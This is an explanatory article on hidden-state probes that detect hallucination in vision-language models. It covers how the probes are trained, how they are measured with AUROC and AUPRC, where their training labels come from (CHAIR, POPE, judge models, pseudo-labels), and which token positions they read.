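# Hidden-state probes for detecting hallucination in vision-language models

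## What a hidden-state probe is and what it tries to detect

A vision-language model takes an image and some text as input and writes text, such as a caption or an answer to a question. Some of what it writes has no support in the image, and this is usually called hallucination. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that takes a vector the model computes while processing the image and writing, and estimates how likely an answer or an object mention is to be hallucinated. This vector is the probe's only input, so the probe doesn't need access to the image or a second model to check the text. Because the vision-language model computes the vector anyway, running a trained probe adds almost no computation.

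### From pixels to the next word

Take a photograph of a kitchen counter with a white mug standing beside a sink, and the question "What is on the counter?"

An image encoder first cuts the photograph into small square patches. *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on vision-language models (Vo, 2026), gives 16 by 16 pixels as a typical patch size. At that size, a photograph of 448 by 448 pixels yields 784 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, then refines the vectors together so that each one also carries information about its patch's surroundings.

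The language model cannot use these vectors directly because its word vectors are in a different space, so a projection maps the image vectors into that space. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model whose projection was a single matrix of learned weights. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small two-layer network that also merges each 2 × 2 block of image features into one vector, which would reduce the 784 vectors to 196. The language model handles the resulting vectors, called visual tokens, much as it handles words.

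The question follows as text tokens (words or pieces of words), and the whole sequence enters the decoder, a stack of layers with the same structure. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) describes how each layer updates the vector at every position in two steps. The attention step adds a vector that depends on the current and earlier positions, and the feed-forward step then adds another that depends on the current position alone. The attention step uses several heads in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to each of the current and earlier positions and passes on the weighted mix of their information. One head might put most of its weight on the visual tokens around the mug.

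A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, write it as h with two indices, one for the position and one for the layer. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers, according to *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026). An input of 250 tokens therefore produces 9,000 hidden states before the model generates any text.

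The last token of the prompt is the query token. The model uses the final layer's hidden state at that position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one ("A", say), appends it to the sequence, and repeats the computation for the next token. Nothing in this loop compares the text with the photograph. If "spoon" is the most probable continuation of "A white mug and a", the answer will mention a spoon even if the photograph doesn't show one.

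Some recent models also add image information inside the decoder. Qwen3-VL, for example, takes features from three levels of its image encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three decoder layers, a technique called DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers nine models that do something similar in three different ways. In such a model, a hidden state from the first layer lacks some of the visual information that a state from the fourth layer can contain.

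### Unsupported by the image, or wrong about the world

Kogilathota and colleagues list three kinds of hallucination identified in earlier work. The spoon is an object hallucination because the answer names a thing that is not there. "A red mug" would be an attribute hallucination, since the mug exists but is white. "A mug in the sink" would be a relation hallucination, since the mug stands beside the sink. Research on captions deals mostly with object hallucinations. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied only object hallucinations in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* because objects give the clearest ground truth.

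A model can also recognize what is in an image and still get a fact about it wrong. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) showed a model a photograph of Mukden Palace in Shenyang, China, and asked where the palace was. The model answered Beijing, and a follow-up question revealed that it had mistaken the building for the Forbidden City. By contrast, the model passed the recognition check for a photograph of a pale tussock moth but placed the species on the east coast of North America, although it is native to Europe and Asia. Looking more carefully would not have corrected the second answer, because a photograph of a moth doesn't show its range.

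Vo and colleagues then used this kind of test to sort the errors of four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On questions about plants and animals, in 51% to 64% of all cases the model recognised the species but still got the fact wrong, even after the question named the species. Failures to recognise the species made up 6% to 26%. Vo and colleagues chose questions that require outside knowledge, so these shares are weak evidence about ordinary captioning. They do show that wrong answers and answers the image does not support can be quite different sets.

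A true statement can also count as a hallucination. CH-Wang and colleagues worked with text, and one of their examples is a passage about a man who buys his wife a Nubian goat. A summary stating that the Nubian goat is a British breed is true, but they count it as a hallucination because the passage doesn't say so. Hallucination here is judged against the image, so the visual equivalent would be a caption that gives the year a monument was built when the image doesn't show it. What a probe detects depends on which of these cases its training labels mark as positive.

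### The linear probe

The simplest probe is a linear one. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a constant (the bias), and p is the estimated probability of hallucination.

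Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. Let h = (0.4, 0.9), w = (1.5, −2) and b = 0.2. The weighted sum, or logit, is 1.5 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.9 + 0.2 = −1.0, and sigmoid(−1.0) is about 0.27, so the estimated risk is 27%. Increasing the first number in h would raise this estimate, and increasing the second would lower it. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it.

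To fit the probe's w and b, the researcher runs the vision-language model over many images, stores the hidden state from a chosen token and layer, and labels each example 1 for hallucinated or 0 for not. The labels may come from a human or machine judge, from yes/no questions such as those in POPE, or from CHAIR, which matches the objects in a caption against the image's annotations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to minimise the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the true label.

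If the example above was a hallucination, the penalty is −ln(0.27), about 1.31. The gradient of the penalty is (p − 1)h with respect to w and p − 1 with respect to b. One step against the gradient with a step size of 0.5 changes w to about (1.65, −1.67) and b to 0.57, which raises the risk for the same hidden state from 0.27 to 0.43. The researcher fits the probe by taking thousands of such steps over thousands of examples, then tests it on examples not used in the fitting.

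The vision-language model is frozen, meaning that none of its own weights change while the probe is trained. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters to learn, compared with about 8 billion in the model. Even a somewhat larger classifier takes little compute. Kogilathota and colleagues needed about 10 hours on one consumer graphics card to run 10,000 examples through eight models and train every probe.

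Probes differ in what they score. An answer-level probe gives one score for a whole answer, while a mention-level probe scores each object mention or token, so it can flag a hallucinated spoon without flagging a mug that is in the image.

### Measuring a detector when most mentions are correct

A mention-level probe might score ten object mentions from captions of kitchen photographs, where two of the mentioned objects are not in the images.

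| Object mention | Risk score | In the image? |
|---|---|---|
| spoon | 0.90 | no |
| bottle | 0.70 | yes |
| chair | 0.60 | no |
| cup | 0.40 | yes |
| table | 0.30 | yes |
| bowl | 0.25 | yes |
| oven | 0.20 | yes |
| sink | 0.15 | yes |
| window | 0.10 | yes |
| mug | 0.05 | yes |

At an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the spoon, the bottle and the chair. It makes one mistake in ten, so its accuracy is 90%. But a detector that never flags anything would still be 80% accurate on the same ten cases, and its accuracy would be even higher if hallucinations were rarer.

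AUROC avoids the problem because it depends only on the ranking of scores, so it needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random hallucinated case scores as riskier than a random correct one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The table has 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs. The spoon scores higher than all eight correct mentions, and the chair scores higher than all of them except the bottle, so AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

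AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is closer to what a user of the alarms would experience. Precision is the share of flagged mentions that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated mentions that the detector flags. A common way to compute the area is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each hallucinated case. Precision is 1 out of 1 at the spoon and 2 out of 3 at the chair, so the average is 0.83. The chance level is the share of cases that are hallucinated, which is 0.2 here.

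A probe can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. Suppose there are now ten bottles, ten cups and so on, with the same scores as before, but still only one spoon and one chair. AUROC stays at 0.94 because the proportion of correctly ordered pairs has not changed. But ten false alarms now rank between the spoon and the chair, so precision at the chair falls to 2 out of 12 and AUPRC drops to 0.58.

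Real captions fall between these two cases. Chen and colleagues scored objects in captions from six open-weight models and found that 15% to 26% were hallucinated, depending on the model. Gemma-4-E4B-it had the lowest rate, so a detector that never flagged anything would be about 85% accurate on it. They compared seven detectors on that model, all of them formulas that need no training and most of which use the model's internals. The best reached an AUROC of 0.80 and an AUPRC of 0.41. That AUPRC is well above the chance level of 0.15, but it means that about three in five flags would be false, averaged over recall levels.

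AUPRC values are hard to compare across tasks without their chance levels. Vo and colleagues report an average of 0.87 for probes that predict whether a model recognises the thing in the picture, where chance is 0.75. For probes that predict whether the model will answer correctly once it has recognised the thing, the average is 0.63 and chance is 0.30.

### The text-only precursors

Hallucination probes began with text-only models. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They fed each sentence to a language model, recorded its hidden states, and trained a small neural network on them to separate true from false. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to keep it from learning a topic's vocabulary instead of something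 about truth. Average accuracy was 71% for one language model and 83% for another. Half the sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The same classifier trained on sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model, reached 54%. The wording alone therefore probably didn't give the answers away, though BERT is a weaker model, so the test can't rule this out. Accuracy also varied by topic. At the best layer of the model that averaged 71%, it was 81% for cities and 61% for animals.

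Those sentences were claims about the world, with no source to check them against. CH-Wang and colleagues instead studied grounded generation, where the prompt contains the material that the output must stick to. Llama-2-13b, a text-only model, summarised news articles, continued conversations from a given piece of knowledge, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Human annotators marked the unsupported spans in its outputs. In detecting whether a response contained any hallucination, the best probes reached F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.75, 0.94 and 0.90 on the three tasks in that order, against 0.55, 0.89 and 0.79 for an expert human judge. The 0.94 is less impressive than it looks, because 70% of responses in the conversation task contained a hallucination and random guessing with a well-chosen bias already scored 0.79.

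Of the text-only studies, this one is closest to the visual problem, with a passage in place of the photograph. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) returned to a broad definition that counts any error as a hallucination, and tested four language models on ten datasets. The probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer. For one 7-billion-parameter model, they reached an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia questions, compared with 0.60 for the average of the model's own output scores. The probes did not generalize to tasks that require different skills. CH-Wang and colleagues had found the same across their three tasks, so doubts about how well these detectors generalize predate their use on images.

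### What an image adds

A text source enters the language model as words, the same medium as the model's output. A photograph first goes through an encoder and a projection, and each can lose detail. If the encoder's vectors do not distinguish a spoon from a knife handle, no later layer can recover the difference from the image, and neither can a probe on the decoder's hidden states. The probe can at best detect signs that the visual evidence was weak.

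The language model can also write a word because it fits the preceding text. For example, it can write "spoon" when describing a kitchen counter because kitchen counters often have spoons on them. Kogilathota and colleagues name the mismatch between such linguistic expectations and the visual evidence as a common explanation for hallucination. The same expectations also produce correct answers, so an answer labeled "correct" in the training data may not have depended on the image. To keep such cases out of their question set, Vo and colleagues replaced each image with a white canvas and removed every question that any of their models still answered correctly.

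The problem persists in better models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 current models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that people find easy, 58% of which include an image. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. These included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounts (23%). A language model assigned these causes. A second model, working separately, agreed on the cause in 84% of cases and put the visual share at 72%.

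More computation at answer time helped little with vision. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, the share of question families that it solved on every attempt fell by 42 points in mathematics and algorithmic tasks, but by only 3 points in vision. The 73% is a share of errors on questions chosen because some model had already failed them, so it is not an error rate for everyday use. It also covers perception errors in general, of which invented objects are only one possible kind, though a wrong count or position is still content that the image does not support. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

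### Access to the model's internals

A probe needs hidden states, and a company that offers its model only through an online service does not normally share them. CH-Wang and colleagues noted in 2023 that a shift to closed services would limit probing to people with privileged access. For example, only their developers could train probes on the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*. Outsiders have to work with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

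Chen and colleagues distinguish white-box methods, which use hidden states or attention weights, from black-box methods, which use only the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens. The black-box methods did worse in their comparison, with average AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.72, against 0.73 to 0.81 for the white-box methods.

Most of the published results come from models of about 2 to 13 billion parameters. Lack of access to larger models does not fully explain this, because Qwen3-VL is available with open weights at 32 and 235 billion. Kogilathota and colleagues ran all their models on a card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and Vo and colleagues used a single card with 40. Those two Qwen3-VL models would not fit on either card without heavy compression. Outside researchers with the budget could now test how well probes work on much larger models.

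## Where the training labels come from

A probe learns to predict its training labels. If the labels mark every object missing from a list as hallucinated, it learns to predict which objects are missing from that list. Label sources differ in price and, more importantly, in whether they tend to mislabel accurate content as hallucinated or hallucinated content as accurate.

### Object annotations

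CHAIR dates from 2018 and is still a standard way to label captions. It normally runs on photographs from COCO, an image collection whose annotators marked 80 kinds of object wherever they saw them. A script searches the model's caption for the names of these kinds and a fixed set of synonyms. If the caption names a kind that the annotators did not mark in that image, the script counts a hallucination. Two scores summarise the counts:

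CHAIRi (instance score) = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIRs (sentence score) = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

Suppose four captions of kitchen photographs mention ten objects in total, and one caption includes a spoon and a chair that the annotators did not mark. CHAIRi is 2/10, or 20%, and CHAIRs is 1/4, or 25%. If the spoon and the chair were in different captions, CHAIRi would stay the same and CHAIRs would rise to 50%. A probe trains on the label for each object mention, hallucinated or not, rather than on either score. Because the annotations already exist, labeling another thousand captions of COCO images takes almost no extra work.

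*CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) checked the script's verdicts on captions of 500 COCO images and found that 127 of the 440 hallucinations it counted for Qwen3-VL-8B were miscounts. In 80 cases the caption used "orange" as a colour and the script counted it as the fruit. Another 44 were mostly verb forms, because the script reduces "seated" to "seat", which it treats as a chair, and "tied" to "tie". Two were objects in negations such as "no dog". The size of the problem varies a lot between models.

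| Model | Hallucinations by CHAIR | Miscounts among them | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 431 | 9 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 214 | 51 | 156 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 440 | 127 | 318 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 491 | 140 | 332 |

The older LLaVA model writes short captions and rarely mentions details such as an orange jacket, so only 2% of the hallucinations the script counts for it are the script's own errors. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share is 29%. A script that produced decent training labels a few years ago can therefore produce poor ones for a newer model, even on the same images.

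Removing the miscounts still leaves errors in the annotations. Wang and Lai had Claude Opus 5.5 check the images for the remaining 313 hallucinations twice, and it judged the object absent both times in only 58 cases. In 114 cases the word meant something else, such as "vessel" in "vessel sink", which the script counts as a boat. Another 33 objects were in the photograph, 41 were borderline members of their category, and 67 got split or unclear verdicts. The two passes agreed on 82% of items, so 58 is a rough figure. Counting every object judged absent in at least one pass raises it to 99, less than a quarter of the original 440.

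CHAIR also misses hallucinations, because it only checks words in its vocabulary. In one of Wang and Lai's examples, a caption mentions a coffee maker and a blender that are not in the picture, and CHAIR flags neither. AMBER, whose annotated images are used for both captions and yes/no questions, has the same weakness with its own vocabulary. Claude Opus 5.5 was run twice to check the nouns in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions of 500 AMBER images. It judged the object absent in both runs for 312 nouns, and 153 of these were outside AMBER's vocabulary. A probe trained on AMBER's labels would therefore get no positive examples from about half of this model's hallucinations.

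### Written descriptions

Images without object annotations often come with a description, which can be used instead to check which objects are present. In *TruthPrInt*, Duan, Kong and colleagues (2025) had three vision-language models describe 3,439 images that came with detailed descriptions, then found the nouns in the output. They labelled a noun hallucinated if the object did not appear in the reference description. For MiniGPT-4, an early open model, this produced 2,716 hidden states labelled hallucinated and the same number labelled truthful.

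Labeling against a written description works for any kind of object, not just COCO's 80. But COCO's annotators were supposed to mark every instance of those 80 kinds, whereas someone writing a description includes only what seems worth mentioning. If the description of the kitchen photograph covers the mug, the sink and the counter, and the model correctly adds a towel hanging behind them, the towel is labeled "hallucinated". Omissions like this always cause real objects to be labeled as hallucinated, never the reverse. They mainly affect small, ordinary or background objects, so a probe can partly succeed by learning which things people leave out of descriptions.

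Duan and colleagues' detector caught about a fifth of the labelled hallucinations when they allowed false alarms on 1% of truthful cases. Some of the labelled hallucinations it missed may have been real objects that the description left out, in which case the detector was right not to flag them.

### Yes/no questions

A yes/no benchmark avoids the problem of finding objects in free text. POPE uses 500 COCO images with at least three annotated objects each, and has six questions per image of the form "Is there a spoon in the image?". The official answer is yes for three questions about annotated objects and no for three about objects that the annotators did not mark. POPE has three variants, which differ in how the unmarked objects are chosen: at random, by how common they are in the collection, or, in the adversarial variant, by how often they appear together with the objects in the image.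 Each variant has 1,500 "yes" questions and 1,500 "no" questions.

To train a probe, a researcher compares the model's answer with the reference answer and labels every mismatch as a hallucination. The same label therefore covers both inventing an object (answering yes when asked about an absent spoon) and overlooking one (answering no when the spoon is visible).

The official answers inherit COCO's annotation errors. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 images by consensus. Of the "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had marked parsley on a plate as broccoli, for example, and a scooter as a motorcycle. Only 1.7% of the "no" answers were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. Most of those errors involved objects that are hard to spot, such as a person behind glass. The adversarial variant had more ambiguous "no" answers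 (7.3%) than the random one (1.3%), since an object that usually accompanies the others in the image is more likely to be there.

The 9% error rate matters because the errors collect in the class that the probe is supposed to learn. A model that answered every question correctly would disagree with the official answer on 93 of 1,000 such "yes" questions, and all 93 answers would enter the training data as hallucinations. Neuhaus and Hein's results for InternVL2.5-26B, a good but imperfect model, come close to this. On the random variant, it gave 98 wrong "no" answers by the official labels but only 9 by the corrected ones, while its wrong "yes" answers rose from 60 to 111. So at least 89 of the 158 answers that POPE marks as wrong were either right or undecidable, and at least 51 answers that POPE marks as right affirmed an object that is not there.

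The same errors distort the evaluation of a finished detector. *SpecLook* (2026), a method for speeding up vision-language agents, scores how reliable an answer is. On answers from DeepEyes-7B, the AUROC of this score is 0.81 with POPE's labels and 0.90 with the corrected ones. Of the answers the method accepted after a single look at the image, 234 are wrong according to POPE's labels. With the corrected labels, 137 of these are right and 41 are dropped as ambiguous.

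### Marking individual tokens

Captions and longer answers contain false colours, counts and positions as well as false objects. To label these errors, someone has to compare the text with the image and mark the wrong words. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) introduced M-HalDetect, a set of 16,000 fine-grained annotations on detailed image descriptions. According to the survey *Fake Artificial Intelligence Generated Contents (FAIGC)* (2024), their detector can use a third class, "analysis", for text that is subjective or not about the image, because not everything in such descriptions is true or false. A remark that the kitchen looks cosy would probably belong in this class.

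This kind of marking takes many people. *ZINA* (2026) employed 211 annotators to label 6,900 outputs from twelve models, then added 20,000 synthetic samples. A script can produce COCO-based labels in seconds, but they cover only objects.

Annotators also have to agree on which words carry the error. *MHALO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "black pants" for an image with a black shirt and white pants. The mistake could be in "black" or in "pants". Label sets follow conflicting conventions in such cases. If a white mug is captioned "a red mug", MHALO's annotators mark only "red", the smallest part that needs correction. HalLoc, another token-level dataset, marks both "red" and "mug". CHAIR counts "mug" as correct because the image contains a mug. Even if they worked correctly, probes trained on these three sets of labels would not all learn the same answer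 for the token "mug".

MHALO is a test set of 2,155 items: 500 from M-HalDetect, 500 from a similar human-labelled set, 1,000 from mathematical solutions in which its makers planted errors, and 155 newly annotated by hand. Three of its authors reviewed 200 items, and a majority of them approved the annotations in 95%. Their agreement was 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement.

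In *HalLoc*, Park, Kim and Kim (2025) got token labels without annotators by inserting errors into correct texts about images. They took existing questions about the same images and prepared a wrong answer to each that a model might plausibly give. For a photograph of a glass window and a wooden shelf, for example, the wrong answer might be a glass shelf. GPT-4 then found the place in the text that answers the question and swapped in the wrong answer, or wrote a new phrase if there was no such place. Since the inserted words are known, a program can label every token. This produced 155,953 samples. The captions among them average 58 words, of which 2.7 are hallucinated.

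Park and colleagues had crowd workers check 300 samples, and the planted words were false in 91% of them, so about one in eleven hallucination labels marks something that is true of the image. On the planted objects in captions, CHAIR had an F1 score of 0.04, barely better than the 0.02 from labelling every word as hallucinated. Many of those objects were probably outside CHAIR's vocabulary.

A planted error may not resemble a real one, however, because the model under study processed the word "glass" in a finished sentence instead of generating it. Park and colleagues trained one detector on hidden states from several vision-language models and another on the text and image alone. For objects in captions, the detector without hidden states reached an F1 score of 0.68, against 0.58 for the best version with them. On short answers the hidden states helped, especially with attributes (0.94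 with them, 0.77 without). Park and colleagues suspect that hidden states become less informative in long responses but leave the question open. Another possible reason is that GPT-4's edits leave traces in the wording, which a text-based detector can pick up. *HalluWord* (2026), a benchmark for word-level detection, avoids planted errors by using text that the models wrote themselves.

### Judge models

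The most convenient way to label answers to questions is to use another model. Kogilathota and colleagues gave GPT-4 each question, the reference answer and the vision-language model's answer, and used it to classify whether the model's answer contained a hallucination. They labelled 10,000 answers from each of eight models this way, about half of them to questions from AMBER and POPE. Three experts then labelled 200 examples by hand. Agreement among the experts was high (Fleiss' kappa of 0.89), and GPT-4's labels matched their consensus on 97% of the examples.

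The judge's agreement with people is good, but the test was easier than it seems. Two thirds of the dataset's questions call for a yes or a no, which is easy to compare with the reference answer. Only around 11% of answers are hallucinations, so a judge that accepted every answer would agree with people on about 89% of typical cases. A typical sample of 200 answers would contain about 22 hallucinations, so the six disagreements could be a serious weakness if most were hallucinations that the judge missed. The judge also compares only text, so if the reference answer is wrong, as many of POPE's are, it repeats the error. Kogilathota and colleagues list the judge's biases and occasional mistakes among the limits of their work.

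Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSCAN*, used a judge that also sees the image. They start from the answer that the target model itself is most likely to give, so the labels describe that model's own failures and not errors that some other model might make. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives the image, the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. It divides its probability among three verdicts:

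- entailment, when the answer agrees with the reference and the image clearly supports any extra detail;
- contradiction, when the answer conflicts with the reference or the image;
- uncertainty, when the image does not settle the matter.

Tong and colleagues average these probabilities over several rounds and label the answer hallucinated if contradiction and uncertainty together outweigh entailment. For example, an answer with averages of 0.45 for entailment, 0.30 for contradiction and 0.25 for uncertainty counts as hallucinated, even though entailment is the most probable verdict. The rule counts unverifiable details against an answer, as it does false ones, which suits a definition of hallucination as content that the image does not support.

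These labels agreed with human labels in 95% to 99% of cases, in samples of 100 answers from each of four datasets. The annotators had excluded ambiguous questions and faulty references, so agreement on unfiltered data would be lower. In one of the judge's errors, the model was asked how many pages there were in a photograph of eight pages on a bed. It answered "at least 6", which is literally true but a poor answer to that question, and the judge accepted it as entailment.

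Judges do worse when they have no reference answer and must find the exact words that are wrong. This is the task in MHALO, where Cai and colleagues count a marked stretch of text as correct if it overlaps enough with the human marking. GPT-4o was the best of nine general-purpose models in 2025, with an F1 score of 0.41. A 4-billion-parameter model they trained for the task scored nearly 13 points higher. Newer general-purpose models may also do much better. Still, the 97% for whole answers is weak evidence that labels for single tokens are accurate.

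### Labels from the hidden states themselves

Wang and Lai's CLOSE trains a linear probe, which they call the scorer, without any human or judge labels. It starts from four quantities that tend to differ between real and hallucinated objects, and computes each of them for every object mention in a set of captions:

- Image dependence. The model processes the same caption again with a plain grey image. The signal is 1 − cos(h, h′), where h and h′ are the hidden states at the first token of the mention with the real and the grey image, and cos is the cosine similarity. A low value suggests that the word did not depend on the photograph.
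- Novelty. This measures how little the hidden state resembles its ten nearest neighbours among mentions from other images.
- Visual drift. Six main directions summarise the hidden states of the image's visual tokens. The signal is the drop, between the start of the caption and the token before the mention, in the share of the hidden state that lies along these directions.
- Hesitation. A late layer's hidden state just before the mention gives a rough probability for every possible next word. The signal is the entropy of these probabilities, which is high when many words are in the running.

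The four signals have different scales, so the method replaces each value with its rank among all stored mentions, from near 0 for the least suspicious to 1 for the most. It then adds each mention's four ranks and ranks the sums. A spoon with ranks of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 has a sum of 3.0, while a mug with 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 has a sum of 1.0.

The top 12.5% of mentions get the pseudo-label "hallucinated", the bottom 50% get "real", and the method leaves the doubtful rest out of training. With 800 stored mentions, that gives 100 hallucinated examples, 400 real ones, and 300 left out. The method then trains a logistic regression, the same kind of linear probe as before, to predict these pseudo-labels from the hidden states, with extra weight on the rarer "hallucinated" class.

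The new probe ranks all 800 mentions, including those that had no label. The next pseudo-labels come from a weighted average of two rankings, with a weight of 0.8 on the probe's ranking and 0.2 on the original four-signal ranking. Suppose a mention of a chair had an original rank of 0.80, too low for a label. If the probe ranks it at 0.95, its average is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.92, and it will probably be labeled as hallucinated in the next round. The method refits the probe this way ten times. Keeping some weight on the original signals in every round limits how far the probe can drift from training on labels derived from its own rankings.

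The finished probe detects hallucinations better than the signals used to train it. For Qwen3-VL-8B on COCO, the sum of the four signals has an AUROC of 0.78, and the probe reaches 0.91. No single signal would have been enough for every model. On Wang and Lai's COCO development images, visual drift has an AUROC of 0.72 for LLaVA-1.5-7B but only 0.51, close to chance, for Qwen3-VL-8B. Novelty has an AUROC of 0.53 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.71 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Because the four signals are so different, their errors partly cancel out, and a linear probe fitted to hundreds of examples at once probably cannot reproduce many of the errors that remain.

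The scorer needs only 100 to 200 unlabelled images, and across four models it reaches 90% to 94% of the AUROC of a probe trained on real labels. This ratio slightly overstates the scorer's performance, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the labelled probe had an AUROC of 0.97 and the scorer 0.90, the ratio would be 93%, but the scorer would have only 85% of the labelled probe's advantage over guessing.

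Wang and Lai also used labels to choose the layers, relying on 1,000 COCO and 160 AMBER images with official annotations, and they set values such as the 12.5% on development data. The comparison with the labelled probe uses these same development images, so it may be slightly optimistic. Anyone applying the method to a new model needs a labelled set for this step or has to hope that similar layers will work. Once these settings are fixed, the scorer can train on new images without labels. Wang and Lai combine it with self-asking to correct captions during generation.

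### How a probe learns the labeller's mistakes

Random label errors do limited harm to training, because a probe fitted to thousands of examples cannot predict them and mostly averages them out, but they lower the measured score. For example, a probe might separate real hallucinations from correct mentions with an AUROC of 0.90, while 29% of the "hallucinations" in the test set are correct mentions labeled wrongly, as for Qwen3-VL-8B under CHAIR. If the probe scores these mislabeled mentions like any other correct mention, it ranks them above other correct mentions only half of the time. The measured AUROC is then 0.71 × 0.90 + 0.29 × 0.50, or about 0.78.

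CHAIR's miscounts are systematic, though. Most involve the word "orange", and the hidden state at that token surely reveals which word it is, so a probe trained on CHAIR's labels can learn that "orange" means hallucination. If it does, and ranks the miscounts above correct mentions 99% of the time, its measured AUROC becomes 0.71 × 0.90 + 0.29 × 0.99, or 0.93. That is 15 points higher, but the probe is now worse for its users because it flags every orange jacket as a hallucination.

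Holding out test images does not expose this, because the same script labels the test captions and makes the same mistake there. Judge models carry the same risk. If a judge accepts vague counts, a probe trained on its verdicts learns to accept them too, and is scored as correct on test labels from the same judge. CLOSE's pseudo-labels are safer in this one respect. They miss the errors that the four signals miss, but Wang and Lai test the scorer against annotations that were not used to make the pseudo-labels, so those misses lower its score.

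Labelling the test set by a different method from the training set exposes errors that the two sets would otherwise share, and RePOPE's corrected answers make this possible for POPE. A small human check of the labels is a weaker safeguard, because a systematic mistake that affects one answer in a hundred would appear only about twice in a sample of 200, too rarely for anyone to recognise a pattern.

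## Which token the probe reads

Once an example has a label, the researcher has to choose which hidden state to pair with it. A state contains information only from its own position and earlier ones, so a probe on an early state can give an early warning but can't use information from later positions.

### Six points between the image and the finished answer

| Reading point | What the vector can depend on | What a probe there can estimate |
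|---|---|---|
| Pooled image features | the image, before the language model | whether images like this one tend to cause errors |
| Last image token | the image, inside the language model | the same |
| Query token | the image and the question | whether the coming answer is likely to be wrong |
| Token before an object word | the image, the question and the text so far | whether an unsupported object is likely to come next |
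| Object's first token | all of that, plus the start of the object's name | whether the image supports this object |
| Finished answer | the image, the question and the whole answer | whether the answer contains a hallucination anywhere |

Pooled image features are the unweighted average of the image encoder's patch vectors. They are not strictly a hidden state, because the language model has not processed them. At the last image token, the language model has processed the whole image but, if the question follows the image, none of the question. In both cases the probe's score depends only on the image, so "Is there a mug on the counter?" and "Is there a spoon on the counter?" get the same score, even if the model answers only the spoon question wrongly.

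The query token is the earliest position that follows both the image and the question. The model predicts the first token of its answer from the query token's final-layer state. For a yes/no question, that first token is usually the whole answer, so the answer is largely determined by this point. For a caption, the first token may be "The", and the rest of the text is not yet determined.

Suppose the model has written "A white mug and a", and the state at the final "a" gives "spoon" a probability of 0.4 and "cup" 0.3. If the system samples the next word from these probabilities, either can follow, but a probe at "a" gives the same score in both cases because it reads the state before the word is chosen. If "spoon" is chosen, it is part of the input at the next position, so the attention heads there can attend to visual tokens that match a spoon.

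The hidden state after the last word can reflect everything before it, including a contradiction between the beginning and end of the answer. But the model has already generated the full answer by then, so a system meant to prevent the error has to restart generation.

### HALP's comparison of the early points

Kogilathota and colleagues compared the three earliest reading points. They took 10,000 image-question pairs from six benchmarks: 3,926 from AMBER, 2,784 from HaloQuest (adversarial questions), 1,230 from POPE, 885 from MME (a broad test of perception and reasoning), 617 from HallusionBench (visual illusions) and 558 from MathVista (mathematics with figures). Eight open-weight models with 2.2 to 12 billion parameters answered the questions, and a judge model labelled the answers.

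For each model and reading point, they trained a separate three-layer network with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. A random 80% of the questions went into training and the other 20% into testing, with the same mix of error types in both parts. These are the AUROCs, with both kinds of token read at the final decoder layer:

| Model | Image features | Last image token | Query token |
|---|---|---|---|
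| Gemma-3-12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Phi-4-VL-5.6B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Mean | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

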